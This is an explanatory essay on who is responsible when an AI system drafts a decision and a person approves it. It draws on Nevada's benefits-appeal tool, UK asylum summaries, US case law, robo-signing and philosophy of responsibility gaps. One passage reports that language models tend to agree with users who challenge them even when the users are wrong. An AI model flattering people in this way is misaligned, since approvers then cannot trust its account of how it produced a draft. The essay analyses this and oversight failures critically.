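# Human responsibility when AI prepares a decision and a person approves it

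## What it means to approve work that AI has prepared

In many organisations an AI system now gathers the evidence for a decision and drafts a recommendation, which a person then signs, changes or sends back. Immigration departments, benefit offices, hospitals and courts all have some version of this arrangement. It saves time and a named person still makes the decision, but that person may be signing for evidence they have never seen. Four terms help describe this arrangement. The *preparer* is the person or system, here usually an AI system, that gathers the evidence and drafts the recommendation. The *approver* is the person whose sign-off turns the recommendation into a decision. The *case file* is everything the preparer gives the approver, including the recommendation. The *source record* is the original evidence the preparer used to make the case file, such as a scan, a transcript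 or a court judgment.

### From hearing to signature

When a worker in Nevada appeals a decision about unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing, takes evidence from all sides and issues a written decision within 30 days. Appeals piled up during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the state's employment agency turned to Google for a tool to clear them faster. AP (2026) reported in March that the agency was rolling out the $2.6 million tool after disappointing accuracy had delayed it.

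Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes how an appeal is decided. The parties meet over Zoom, and the hearing is transcribed. The AI system compares the transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then produces a recommended decision. By the time the referee verifies the findings and the sections of law, the AI system has already made most of the choices that shape the result.

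Preparing a decision includes choosing what information to collect. When a Nevada agency tried its AI tool on old appeals, The Nevada Independent reported, the tool sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the appeal documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said both faults had been fixed. The second fault is harder for a referee to catch. A referee who knows the statute can spot a wrong citation by reading the draft, but nothing in the draft shows that the system never processed a document.

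When an AI drafts a decision, it chooses what to leave out and how to summarise the rest. These choices are hard to recognise because every statement in the draft may be true. Suppose a worker testifies at an appeal that she missed three shifts because her manager changed the rota and sent the new one to an old phone number. If the draft records only that she missed three shifts without notice, it is accurate, but leaving out her explanation will probably lose her the appeal.

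The AI then recommends a decision. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI will help decide whether unemployed workers get benefits*, the tool supplies its own analysis of whether to approve, deny or modify the claim, so the referee sees the evidence already arranged in support of an answer. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* gives a similar hypothetical example from student support, in which an AI system categorises and prioritises a message, drafts a reply and suggests which service should deal with it. The member of staff sees a summary and can approve, edit or refer.

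The referee's review can add between 10 and 30 minutes, an agency spokesperson told Carson Now. TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI to help decide if people should receive* explains that if the referee disagrees with the draft, the agency revises it and investigates what happened. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it also means that only disagreement leads to an investigation. The referee's signature also matters later, because a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact, as Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney with Nevada Legal Services, pointed out. If a document is missing and the referee doesn't notice, it may therefore stay missing. Referees who held the hearing themselves have some protection because they remember part of it, while a colleague new to the case would have only the case file to check the draft against.

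### Four ways of being responsible

The technology executive Tony Bader wrote in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that a final signature shows who was accountable but not who shaped the decision. Even accountability needs to be broken down further, because people use "responsible" for several relations, and a person can have one without the others.

*Answerability* means being the person whom others can properly ask for the reasons behind a decision. The legal philosopher R. A. Duff gives an example (Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*). You find your parked car badly damaged, and a neighbour admits to having driven into it. You may demand an explanation at once, but you may not yet blame the neighbour. Swerving to avoid a child would justify the damage, and a steering failure on a well-maintained car would excuse it. *Blameworthiness* means deserving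 moral criticism for a decision or its result, and the neighbour is blameworthy only if no such answer holds up.

*Liability* here means that the law requires someone to pay, repair or accept a penalty, whether or not they are morally at fault. (Duff uses the word more broadly, for moral blame as well as conviction.) A British drugs statute of 1964 imposed liability without moral fault. A person who reasonably believed the powder in his pocket was baking powder was guilty of possession if it was in fact a listed drug. Duff thinks this unjust.

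The remaining kind of responsibility comes with a role. H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to illustrate the different senses of "responsibility", and his classification is the subject of a chapter in *Hart on Responsibility*. A captain is responsible for the ship's safety simply by being captain, even before anything has gone wrong. Likewise, an approver has duties that come with the post, even when every draft is correct.

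A person can be responsible in one of these senses but not another. Suppose the Nevada tool drafts a denial that takes no account of a doctor's letter, and a referee signs it. A failed upload had kept the letter out of the case file and off the list of exhibits, nobody mentioned it at the hearing, and the referee read everything on the list. The claimant can still ask her why she denied the claim, so she is answerable. She has a good excuse, so she is not blameworthy, and she did what her role required. The state may still owe the claimant money, which is liability without anyone's fault. If the letter had been on the list and she had not opened it, she would not have that excuse. If she had opened nothing and the draft happened to be right, nobody would have lost anything and there would be nothing to repay, but she would still have failed in her role.

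### What the signer knew and could have changed

Blame normally depends on two conditions, which *Responsibility without consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) traces back at least to Aristotle. The *knowledge condition* is that the person knew, or could reasonably have known, what they were doing. The *control condition* is that they could have made the outcome different. Duff illustrates both with a guest who breaks a valuable vase. The guest is not to blame if a running child knocked him into it, because he had no control, or if someone had just put the vase behind a door that he then opened, because he could not have known it was there.

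For approvers, the difficulty is usually in judging what they "could reasonably have known". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes the case of John, who presses what he takes to be a light switch, starts a treadmill and breaks Mary's arm. His ignorance does not seem to excuse him, because he had not read a warning sign above the button. The philosopher Holly Smith calls such an earlier lapse a "benighting act", one that leaves a person unaware that a later act is wrong. An approver can make the same kind of lapse by not opening the source record before signing.

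Philosophers dispute how far back the blame reaches. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that John is to blame for ignoring the sign only if he realised at the time that he was doing wrong, or if his failure to realise it resulted from an earlier wrong that he did knowingly. On that view, many approvers who click through a queue without thinking about the risk have an excuse. Critics reply that people could then avoid blame by deliberately not thinking. This reply seems especially strong against approvers, because thinking about the risk is a large part of their job.

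An approver has some control because she can refuse to sign, but that power is of little use if she cannot tell when to use it, so an approver who lacks knowledge may lack effective control as well. However, a person may be responsible even when she could not have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt imagined a man, Jones, who decides for himself to do something that a hidden onlooker would have made him do anyway. Jones seems responsible, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* records a long argument over whether the example works. If it does, a referee may still be responsible for signing even if a supervisor would have overturned her refusal, provided that she signed for her own reasons. Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* for a harm that seems to call for blame although no person meets the conditions for it.

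### What a signature can promise

A person who signs off on work might mean that they redid it, checked it against the source record, found it plausible, or vouch for the process that produced it. The British asylum system shows these differences because the Home Office, the interior ministry, has published some figures and campaigners have obtained others. Asylum interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. A language model writes a short summary of each one, without a recommendation, and an official decides the claim.

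The government's public account comes close to *I redid the work*. The minister Alex Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that decision makers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*). An official who does this, and reaches her own view before turning to the summary, is in roughly the same position as if she had worked without the AI, but she also takes nearly as long. Yet the pilot study, the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), found that officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%. They may have saved this time without skipping anything. The figures imply that they still spent about 49 minutes on a transcript instead of about 72, and a reader who already knows the outline of a story can get through it faster. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using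 AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, therefore goes too far in concluding that the saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. But the officials logged their own times, and we can't tell from the logs whether they read faster or read less. Nobody has published evidence that officials meet the requirement Norris described.

Approval can mean that the approver checked the work against the source record, which takes less effort than redoing it. The approver looks up each statement in the case file. In the pilot this was laborious because the summaries had no references to the transcript. The designers had left them out to reduce technical complexity, and some officials said they saved little time as a result. Even with references, checking the summary against the transcript reveals only what the AI distorted or invented. To find what it omitted, someone has to start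 from the transcript and check whether the summary covers it, which is almost as much work as redoing it. Officials in the pilot relied on specialists, who reviewed every summary for accuracy before any official used it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete.

An approver who reads only the case file can say no more than that they found it plausible. That check has some value, because experienced people notice a date that cannot be right or a law that does not apply. But they cannot notice this way an error that is consistent with the rest of the file, such as a decisive fact missing from an otherwise competent summary. In the pilot's survey, 77% of respondents said that the summary helped them understand a case quickly. This finding reflects how clear the summaries were, and does not show whether they were accurate.

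Approval can also mean *I vouch for the process that made it*. The signer need not have examined this particular case, but she promises that the process makes errors rarely enough and that someone will catch enough of those it does make. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defends something like this for AI agents that take too many small actions for anyone to review one by one. It argues that a person who sets such an agent's rules and inspects its record must answer for the harms her role required her to guard against, even those she could not have foreseen. David Shoemaker has objected that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the relevant reasons in the situation at hand. The paper replies, following Kiener's earlier work, that taking precautions beforehand is already a way of responding to those reasons. It adds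 that being answerable in this sense does not by itself mean being to blame.

The argument fits whoever chose the tool, wrote its instructions and sees its error reports. It fits an asylum caseworker much less well, since she did none of these things. Whoever makes the promise also needs evidence for it. The Home Office extended the summaries to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Illingworth reports that its specialists have since checked 203, of which 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The 22% is not a rate of wrong decisions, because a summary can fail for being unhelpful as well as inaccurate. Reviewers also score whether a summary left out the most important facts, but a bad score on that criterion cannot by itself make the summary fail. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* puts the share checked between April and July at 0.3%, which is best read as an estimate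 because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. Still, a manager who wanted to vouch for this process would have little evidence to offer.

### Automation bias

Approvers do not always know what they are promising. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself, sometimes even when contrary evidence is close at hand. It is different from trust, because someone who studies a tool's record and then relies on it for routine cases may be behaving reasonably. An official may open a transcript intending to check an AI-prepared summary against it, but read it for passages that match the summary and finish having found only that the summary is plausible.

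Research reviewed in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) links algorithmic advice to weaker judgment, even when a person keeps the final say. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that a human check stops being useful once the person treats the machine's suggestion as something they can't challenge. A Nevada lawmaker worried about the benefits tool told Carson Now, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

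Approvers' own reports are weak evidence of whether this has happened to them. None of the officials interviewed after the asylum pilot felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but officials who had been influenced without noticing would have said the same. Experiments that put known errors in front of approvers provide better evidence. The bias does not automatically excuse anyone, because it is well known and therefore foreseeable, and both the approver and the employer who sets the size of the queue can take precautions against it.

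According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), whoever makes a recommendation is responsible for its grounds, and whoever adopts it is responsible for having used judgement rather than reflex. If the adopter used no judgement, responsibility for the decision falls back on whoever is responsible for the recommendation. A junior colleague who drafted the recommendation can be asked about it, but when an AI system drafted it, the claimant's question comes back to the approver, who may have only the system's reasons to give. Which of the four promises can support which kind of responsibility, and what can an approver honestly sign with only the case file to go on?

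## What people who sign other people's work have been held to

Long before AI could prepare files, officials, engineers and bank employees signed files that other people had prepared. Courts and professional bodies set different standards for what such a signature requires. An American cabinet secretary may let subordinates sift the evidence for him, but an engineer may seal only work done under her own direction, and a bank employee who swears to facts in court is supposed to know them himself.

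### The Secretary who had not heard

In 1930 the US Department of Agriculture opened an inquiry into the fees that market agencies charged for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. An examiner took the testimony and an acting secretary heard the oral argument. In June 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture signed an order setting maximum rates. The law allowed him to set rates only after a "full hearing". The agencies brought fifty suits alleging that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew the case only from talking to his staff.

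The government's lawyers replied that courts should presume officials to be conscientious, and that officials need only "take full legal responsibility for their decisions". Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes rejected that argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936). It would have made the Secretary solely responsible for the order, although only an assistant had heard the case argued. Hughes reasoned that courts treat such an official's findings of fact as conclusive because they assume the official has examined the evidence and drawn conclusions from it. "The one who decides must hear," he wrote. The same reasoning applies to the Nevada referee, whose findings of fact a district court will not redo.

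Hughes still allowed a good deal of help. An examiner could take the evidence, competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, and the parties could argue in writing. But the official who made the findings had to "consider and appraise" the evidence that justified them. If the assistant had heard the argument and then made the order himself, the U.S. Supreme Court said, that would have raised only a question of delegation, which it left open. The Court objected to one man making the decision when another had the knowledge.

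The case went back to the lower court, where the Secretary testified about how he had signed. The record, all compiled before he took office, included about 10,000 pages of testimony and over 1,000 pages of statistical exhibits. He read parts of it to get a general sense, decided that the agencies' briefs probably covered the main points, and took those home to read with a transcript of the oral argument. Officials in the Bureau of Animal Industry, which had conducted the government's side of the case, had drafted 180 findings. He discussed these with them, changed a few rates and signed. Asked whether the order was his independent conclusion, he said that it represented his "own independent reactions to the findings" of the Bureau's men.

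Many people who approve AI drafts probably do less than the Secretary did in *Morgan v. United States* (1938). The U.S. Supreme Court still struck down his order, mainly because the market agencies had not seen the 180 findings until the order arrived and so could not contest them. In April, the Court assumed that the Secretary had understood the evidence well enough. When it refused a rehearing in May, it added that he had not made the necessary findings "upon his own consideration of the evidence". The two opinions leave it unclear how much of a record a signer must read, but they are much clearer that, in a contested case like this one, the people affected must be able to answer the government's claims before the decision is final. Their answers can also reveal errors that a signer cannot see, since a market agency knows its own costs and a benefits claimant knows which letters she sent.

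The lawyers in the U.S. Supreme Court also argued about what counts as help and independence. Counsel for the agencies said that where the evidence supported competing inferences, subordinates had to present both sides and leave the choice to the Secretary. The government cited his changes to three important rates as proof that he had used his own judgment. The agencies replied that he could have filled in the whole schedule himself without weighing the evidence. The Court did not rule on either point, but the agencies' reply seems right. An approver who edits every AI draft may still never have checked the files behind it.

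### Limits on questioning the official

The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court for a fourth time in *United States v. Morgan* (1941). The Secretary had set rates for the disputed years at the same level as before, and the district court had let the market agencies question him about how he did it. The justices held that the market agencies should not have been allowed to ask how he reached his conclusions, how thoroughly he had studied the record or what he had discussed with subordinates. They reasoned that courts and administrative agencies should respect each other's independence. They also upheld the new rates, so the market agencies lost their claim to more than half a million dollars in fees that the lower court had been holding.

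After 1941 an official still had a duty to consider the evidence, but the people affected could no longer question him about whether he had, which had been the most direct way to prove that he had not. However, in *Overton Park* (1971) the Supreme Court allowed such questioning on a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, and suggested that it might also be necessary when officials had made no formal findings at the time. Georgetown Law's *Going Beyond* discusses the bad-faith exception in the litigation over a citizenship question in the US census, where the courts looked beyond a Secretary's stated reasons.

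This compromise made more sense when findings took a lot of effort to write. Somebody in the Bureau of Animal Industry had to go through the stockyard evidence to write 180 findings, so the findings were some evidence that a person had studied the record. An AI system can draft a full set of findings for every case in a queue, and the official who signs them gets the protection of formal findings even if nobody has looked at the evidence.

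Ascher and Lewis argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that American law already limits agencies' ability to rubber-stamp regulations written by AI. They cite a federal appeals court's warning that an official who depends on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider public comments. They mainly criticize a proposal from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body in the Trump administration, that would have allotted 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated plan to repeal a rule and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. Their analysis, which they call provisional, covers general rules, not individual claims. It works best against an agency that has written its review times into a plan, because an official who spends 12 minutes on a file without announcing it is much harder to challenge.

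### Seals and affidavits

Engineers work to a stricter rule. A licensed engineer in the United States puts a personal seal on plans, and the code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbids members to sign any plan "not prepared under their direction and control". In 1986 the society's ethics board considered a chief engineer who sealed his staff's plans without checking them in detail, because he trusted the people he had hired and his firm was too big for him to check everything. The board found this unethical and said he should have sealed only plans he had prepared himself or had checked in detail.

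An engineer who directs the work is involved before there is a draft, so she can choose the assumptions, hear about difficulties as they come up and send a colleague back to recalculate. The Secretary of Agriculture had no part in the stockyard inquiry until the evidence was complete. Most people who approve AI drafts are in his position. They can review the result, but somebody else chose the system and wrote its instructions.

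Engineers can lose their licences over plans they sealed but left to someone else. In 1981 two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people, after a change to the steel rods that held them up had doubled the load on a critical connection. Jack Gillum had sealed the structural drawings, and another engineer, Daniel Duncan, ran the project. Missouri revoked both men's licences. A state appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. In Gillum's case it relied on a statute that made the engineer who seals plans responsible for them, so he could not pass that responsibility to Duncan by leaving the work to him.

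Some mortgage companies had employees sign court documents in bulk without checking them. In many American states a lender must go to court to take a borrower's home, and it usually proves the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone with personal knowledge of the facts. Jeffrey Stephan, who ran a document team at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed as many as 10,000 documents a month, or about one a minute if he did nothing else at work. In a deposition for a Maine case in 2010, he agreed that he did not know what an affidavit contained beyond the borrower's name, the figures and his own authority to sign. He did not check that the exhibits were attached, and he did not sign in front of the notary. The press called the practice "robo-signing". Several large lenders suspended foreclosures that autumn, and in 2012 five mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement of about $25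 billion with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses.

Many of the borrowers did owe the money, but a correct figure was no defence, because Stephan had sworn to knowledge that he did not have. An affidavit stating only that he had looked at the figures would have been honest, but a court might well have refused to allow a foreclosure based on it. An approver who has seen only the case file faces the same difficulty. She can honestly say only that the recommendation looked plausible, and whoever relies on her signature must decide whether that is enough. Lawyers who sign court filings have a similar duty.

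### Trusting a subordinate

People can reasonably sign work they have not verified themselves. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if she has good reason to think that somebody else has that evidence. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, some of whom would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. A scientist who insisted on checking everything herself would know less. In later work Hardwig added that such trust depends on the other person's character as well as their skill. They must be truthful, competent and careful, and must recognise where their competence ends.

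On Hardwig's view, the Secretary of Agriculture was not irrational to rely on officials who understood livestock accounts better than he did. But he relied on the Bureau, which had prosecuted the case, so he had reason to doubt that its staff had weighed the agencies' evidence fairly, however competent they were. A signer who cannot judge the work can still ask who did it and what they stood to gain.

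If a signer trusts work that turns out to be wrong, the signer's blame may trace back to an earlier lapse, which Holly Smith calls a "benighting act". Her example in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) is a doctor who damages a premature baby's sight with too much oxygen because he has not read a recent journal article on the danger. Smith found it hard to say whether the injury makes him more blameworthy than a doctor who neglects the same journal but never treats such a baby.

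Suppose a manager checks a new caseworker's first hundred files against the source records, finds them sound and then checks only a few each month. If file 400 contains an invented date, it is hard to find an earlier failure to blame her for. If she had never checked any files, or had ignored complaints, blame for the error could easily be traced to that failure. Stephan was not ignorant in the relevant way, because even if he did not know that a particular affidavit was wrong, he knew that he had not read it.

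An error may also have passed through many people. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in a 1980 article on public officials. When many people contribute to a decision, it is difficult to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson wanted to judge each person by what they contributed and what they could have foreseen, including the kinds of mistake that their organisation was likely to make. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because leaders can turn "taking responsibility" into a ritual that has no consequences for them. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because that excuses everyone in it.

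Thompson's approach works quite well on the foreclosures. Stephan answers for swearing falsely, and the staff who prepared the affidavits answer for any figures they got wrong. The managers who gave Stephan 10,000 documents a month should have foreseen that he would not read them. Blaming any one of them does not excuse the others.

### What an AI preparer lacks

Signers could reasonably rely on subordinates because they could question them, and because subordinates had a reputation to protect and a duty to do the work properly, and others could blame them if they did not.

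An approver can question an AI system too, but its fluent reply may not accurately describe how it produced the draft. People also misremember their reasons, though a caseworker can at least recall whether she opened a letter. Pressing the system may not help, because language models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, as Ascher and Lewis point out. A system that changes its answer when challenged may be correcting a mistake or just agreeing with the approver. A better substitute is to link each statement in the draft to the passage it came from, so that the approver can check it against the source record. The Home Office's asylum summaries had no such links.

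A reputation gives the signer evidence of the quality of someone's past work, but a measured track record can give better evidence. Few offices know how often their own staff are wrong. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that American agencies handled nearly half of their denials of food assistance in 2023 improperly or without adequate notice. They argue that constitutional due process requires agencies to measure AI tools before relying on them, because courts already ask how likely a procedure is to deprive someone of a benefit by mistake. Agencies could then compare the tool with the people it assists. Michigan's labour department used an automated system that accused nearly 40,000 benefit applicants of fraud, and 93% of the accusations were wrong. A check of a few dozen cases would have revealed such a high error rate.

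A signer who relies on a tool's track record needs to understand its limits. If the tool is wrong in 2% of cases and she signs 50 a day, she should expect to sign about one error a day unless she catches it, and she can't tell from the error rate which file it is in. The record also applies only to the version of the system and the kind of case it was measured on. A vendor can replace a model overnight, while the work of a colleague of ten years rarely changes that quickly. A careless caseworker's mistakes are limited to her own files, but when every office in a state uses the same tool, one fault can recur in thousands of files.

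Duty is harder to replace. A conscientious subordinate who notices a missing document will mention it without being asked. Designers can reproduce part of this by having the system list every document it failed to process, but only if they anticipate the problem. Their instructions can also make things worse. Ascher and Lewis note that some instructions may leave an AI system unable to question its premises or to report that an objection deserves a second look.

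Technical measures cannot replace blame. An official in the Bureau of Animal Industry who invented a finding could have lost his job and reputation, which gave the Secretary some reason to believe what he was told. An agency can withdraw an AI system or sue the vendor, and a vendor with money at stake has a reason to test its product. But the system does not deserve criticism and cannot be ashamed of its work. If anyone bears the blame that a careless subordinate would have borne, it must be the people who chose, configured or approved the system. Philosophers who write about responsibility gaps disagree about whether someone is always to blame.

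## Whether AI preparation leaves nobody responsible

Philosophers were arguing about responsibility gaps long before AI systems drafted benefit decisions. They worried that nobody would be responsible for what lifts, planetary rovers and weapons did when no person approved each step. When a person signs every decision, there is always somebody to name, but a gap can remain because that person must also meet the conditions for responsibility. An approver who has seen only the case file may not meet them.

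### Machines that nobody controls

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for things they use. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects a candle to explode. The maker passes control to the user through instructions, written or implied, that describe how the thing will behave. Matthias thought that machines that learn would break this arrangement. His argument treats moral and legal responsibility together.

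1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between courses of action in the light of them.
2. The maker of a learning machine lacks that control, because the machine changes its behaviour in use and nobody can predict what it will do in a given case.
3. The operator often lacks it too, because the machine has information that she does not have or works too fast for her to follow.
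4. So for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be justly responsible.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the work.
6. Society therefore faces harms for which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

One of his examples is a lift that learns by trial and error to adapt to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this.

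Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied similar reasoning to war. Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose wrong targets, the commander did not choose these targets, and punishing a machine that cannot suffer makes no sense. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias, by contrast, thought society had no realistic way to do without the machines that create this gap in responsibility.

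Matthias's fifth premise is weak for most office work. Nevada's referees decided unemployment appeals for decades without an AI system, and could do so again if the state accepted longer queues. His second premise also needs adjusting, because the language models that draft decisions do not usually learn from each case they handle, though they are still hard to predict. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that large bureaucracies could produce responsibility gaps even without learning machines.

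### When a person signs every decision

Matthias considered human approval but rejected it in a footnote. His example was a system that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images, and he called having an expert verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility "the trivial solution". He thought it would not work because the machine was meant for places with no expert, and nobody would need the machine if an expert always came with it. Employers have since paid for both because the machine saves the expert time, though it saves less the more carefully she verifies its output.

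In the case of the worker who missed three shifts because her manager had sent the new rota to an old phone number, the AI's draft leaves out her explanation. A referee who did not hold the hearing, and who sees the draft but not the transcript, signs the denial. Unlike Sparrow's commander, who sent out a weapon without knowing what it would hit, the referee knows whose claim she is denying, and the denial cannot go out unless she signs it. She therefore meets the control condition, at least formally. Her defence, if she has one, is that she did not know about the phone number.

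That defence is weaker than it looks, because the referee, like Jeffrey Stephan with his affidavits, knew that she had not seen the evidence. She was taking a risk. If she could have requested the transcript with one email, or had heard that the tool was dropping testimony, the risk was unreasonable and she is to blame in the ordinary way. If she had no such warning and no practical way to check, we turn to the people who put her in that position. In Matthias's examples, the nature of the job leaves the operator with less information than the machine. Here the agency created that gap by designing a screen without a transcript, so it can hardly claim that her ignorance was unavoidable.

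A gap in blame remains when everyone acted reasonably and the harm happened anyway, or when many people made small mistakes, none of which seems bad enough to match the result. The second case is the old problem of many hands. AI makes it worse by adding developers and data suppliers to the chain and by making it harder for any of them to foresee the effects of their contribution.

### What a signature supplies

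Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, only one of which concerns blame. A *culpability gap* opens when AI makes outcomes so hard to predict or control that people who contributed to a harm have a legitimate excuse. A *moral accountability gap* opens when people can no longer explain their actions to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. A *public accountability gap* opens when officials cannot give courts, parliaments and citizens the explanations they owe them. An *active responsibility gap* opens when the people who design, buy or use a system do not realise that they have duties to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil them. Culpability here is what earlier sections called blameworthiness, and both kinds of accountability are forms of answerability.

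A signature does not fully close any of these gaps. It helps most with public accountability, because a claimant who loses an appeal knows whose decision it was. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how digital systems tend to move discretion from the officials who deal with the public to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors and whose work the public rarely sees. In Nevada the referee signs, but whoever configured the tool helped decide which testimony counts as relevant. American courts also seldom let anyone question an official about how she studied the record, so the public gets her name and a set of reasons that the AI system wrote.

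For culpability, a signature identifies someone to blame, but that person may not deserve it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the philosopher John Danaher's warning that people who want someone punished may settle for a scapegoat. The approver is an easy one to find. As for moral accountability, the referee can explain why she signed and repeat the reasons in the draft, but she cannot tell the worker whether the draft fairly reports what the worker said.

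Signatures may even widen the active responsibility gap. A developer who knows that a person will review every draft can expect the reviewer to catch the remaining errors, while the reviewer assumes that the developer has tested the tool. Khomkhunsorn, in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, argues that AI creates gaps in accountability and active responsibility, but not in culpability. That seems nearly right for approvals. When a bad decision gets through, it is usually possible to find somebody who was careless, but much harder to find somebody who can explain the decision or who thought it was their job to prevent the error.

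Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that making AI systems explainable is not enough to close the responsibility gaps, and not always necessary. An explanation that comes months after the event and that only specialists can follow does not help the person who had to sign. A commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon can be to blame for the civilians it kills even if nobody can explain why it fired. By the same reasoning, a manager who rolls out a drafting tool knowing that it skips documents cannot use its opacity as an excuse.

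### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy comes from the debate about weapons. Many governments and campaigners had agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but they had no detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person present is not enough. Someone whose whole job is to push a button when a light goes on is "in the loop" but has no meaningful control.

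The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person controls an action if it comes from a decision-making process that responds to reasons and that she has accepted as her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow this account, treat the machine as part of the process, and derive two conditions. *Tracking* requires the people and machines together to respond to the relevant facts and human reasons. *Tracing* requires that the results lead back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci later specified that this person must understand what the system can and cannot do, know that others may hold her responsible for its behaviour, and be capable of fulfilling that role.

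Tracking depends on what would have happened if things had been different. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate with a tennis match. You watch Federer reach match point against Nadal in the Wimbledon final, switch off the television and conclude that he has won. But rain has stopped play and the BBC is showing last year's final. When play resumes, Federer does win. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but it isn't knowledge, because you would have believed it even if he had lost.

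An approver who reads only a summary may miss a fact that should affect the decision. Suppose the worker gives no reason for missing her shifts at one hearing, but explains about the phone number at another. If the AI's draft is the same in both cases, the referee's decision will be the same too, so even a correct denial will be correct only by luck.

However, tracking is a condition on the whole arrangement, so the approver need not meet it herself. If the tool reliably reports such explanations, the decision will change when the testimony changes, even though the referee never opens a transcript. The system she is part of then tracks the evidence without any contribution from her.

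Tracing gives a similar result. The referee may understand the tool's general weaknesses and accept that people will hold her responsible, but she cannot fulfil that role if she has no way to spot an error in this file. Tracing requires only one suitable person, though, and that could be a manager who sees the error reports and can withdraw the tool. If nobody in the agency knows how often the tool omits testimony, the condition is not met, however many people have signed. The signatures can also hide this failure. Baum and colleagues concede that their own scheme of documented instructions and regular inspections could decay into "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator without changing what the AI system does. They add that if nobody can genuinely oversee a system, the responsible choice is to delay using it.

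The theory's weak point is the phrase "relevant reasons". An agency may want to clear a backlog, while a claimant wants someone to take her testimony into account. A tool that produces short, confidently worded denials might respond very well to the agency's wish. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave whose reasons count to be decided case by case. Baum and colleagues follow Herman Veluwenkamp in requiring the system to respond to the reasons people ought to act on, regardless of what actually motivates them. That rules out the worst cases, but somebody still has to decide what those reasons are, and in a benefits office the law is the obvious place to look.

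### Doubts about the gap

Some philosophers think this worry is misplaced. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) that moral responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technologies. People respond to harm in many ways, such as asking for reasons, judging character or demanding amends, and if one response does not fit an AI system or its users, another probably will. This is a good reply to the claim that AI leaves nothing to be done, but one response cannot always replace another. If the worker asks why she lost her benefits and the agency tells her that it has corrected the tool, the correction is valuable to her but does not answer her question.

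Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), challenged the pessimists to say exactly when responsibility gaps occur and why they matter. If everyone took reasonable care, and fewer people than before received wrong decisions, it seems good that nobody is to blame. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post-responsibility era?* (2022) raises the similar question of whether it would be so bad if nobody deserved blame for harm caused by AI.

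Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that people who can escape blame have less incentive to prevent harm, and that victims are less likely to receive compensation. Königs could reply that fines and a compensation fund would deal with both problems, and he may be right as far as blame goes. But the worker would still not have a reason for the decision. A state that stops somebody's income owes them a reason even if no official did anything wrong, so the more serious gap is in answerability.

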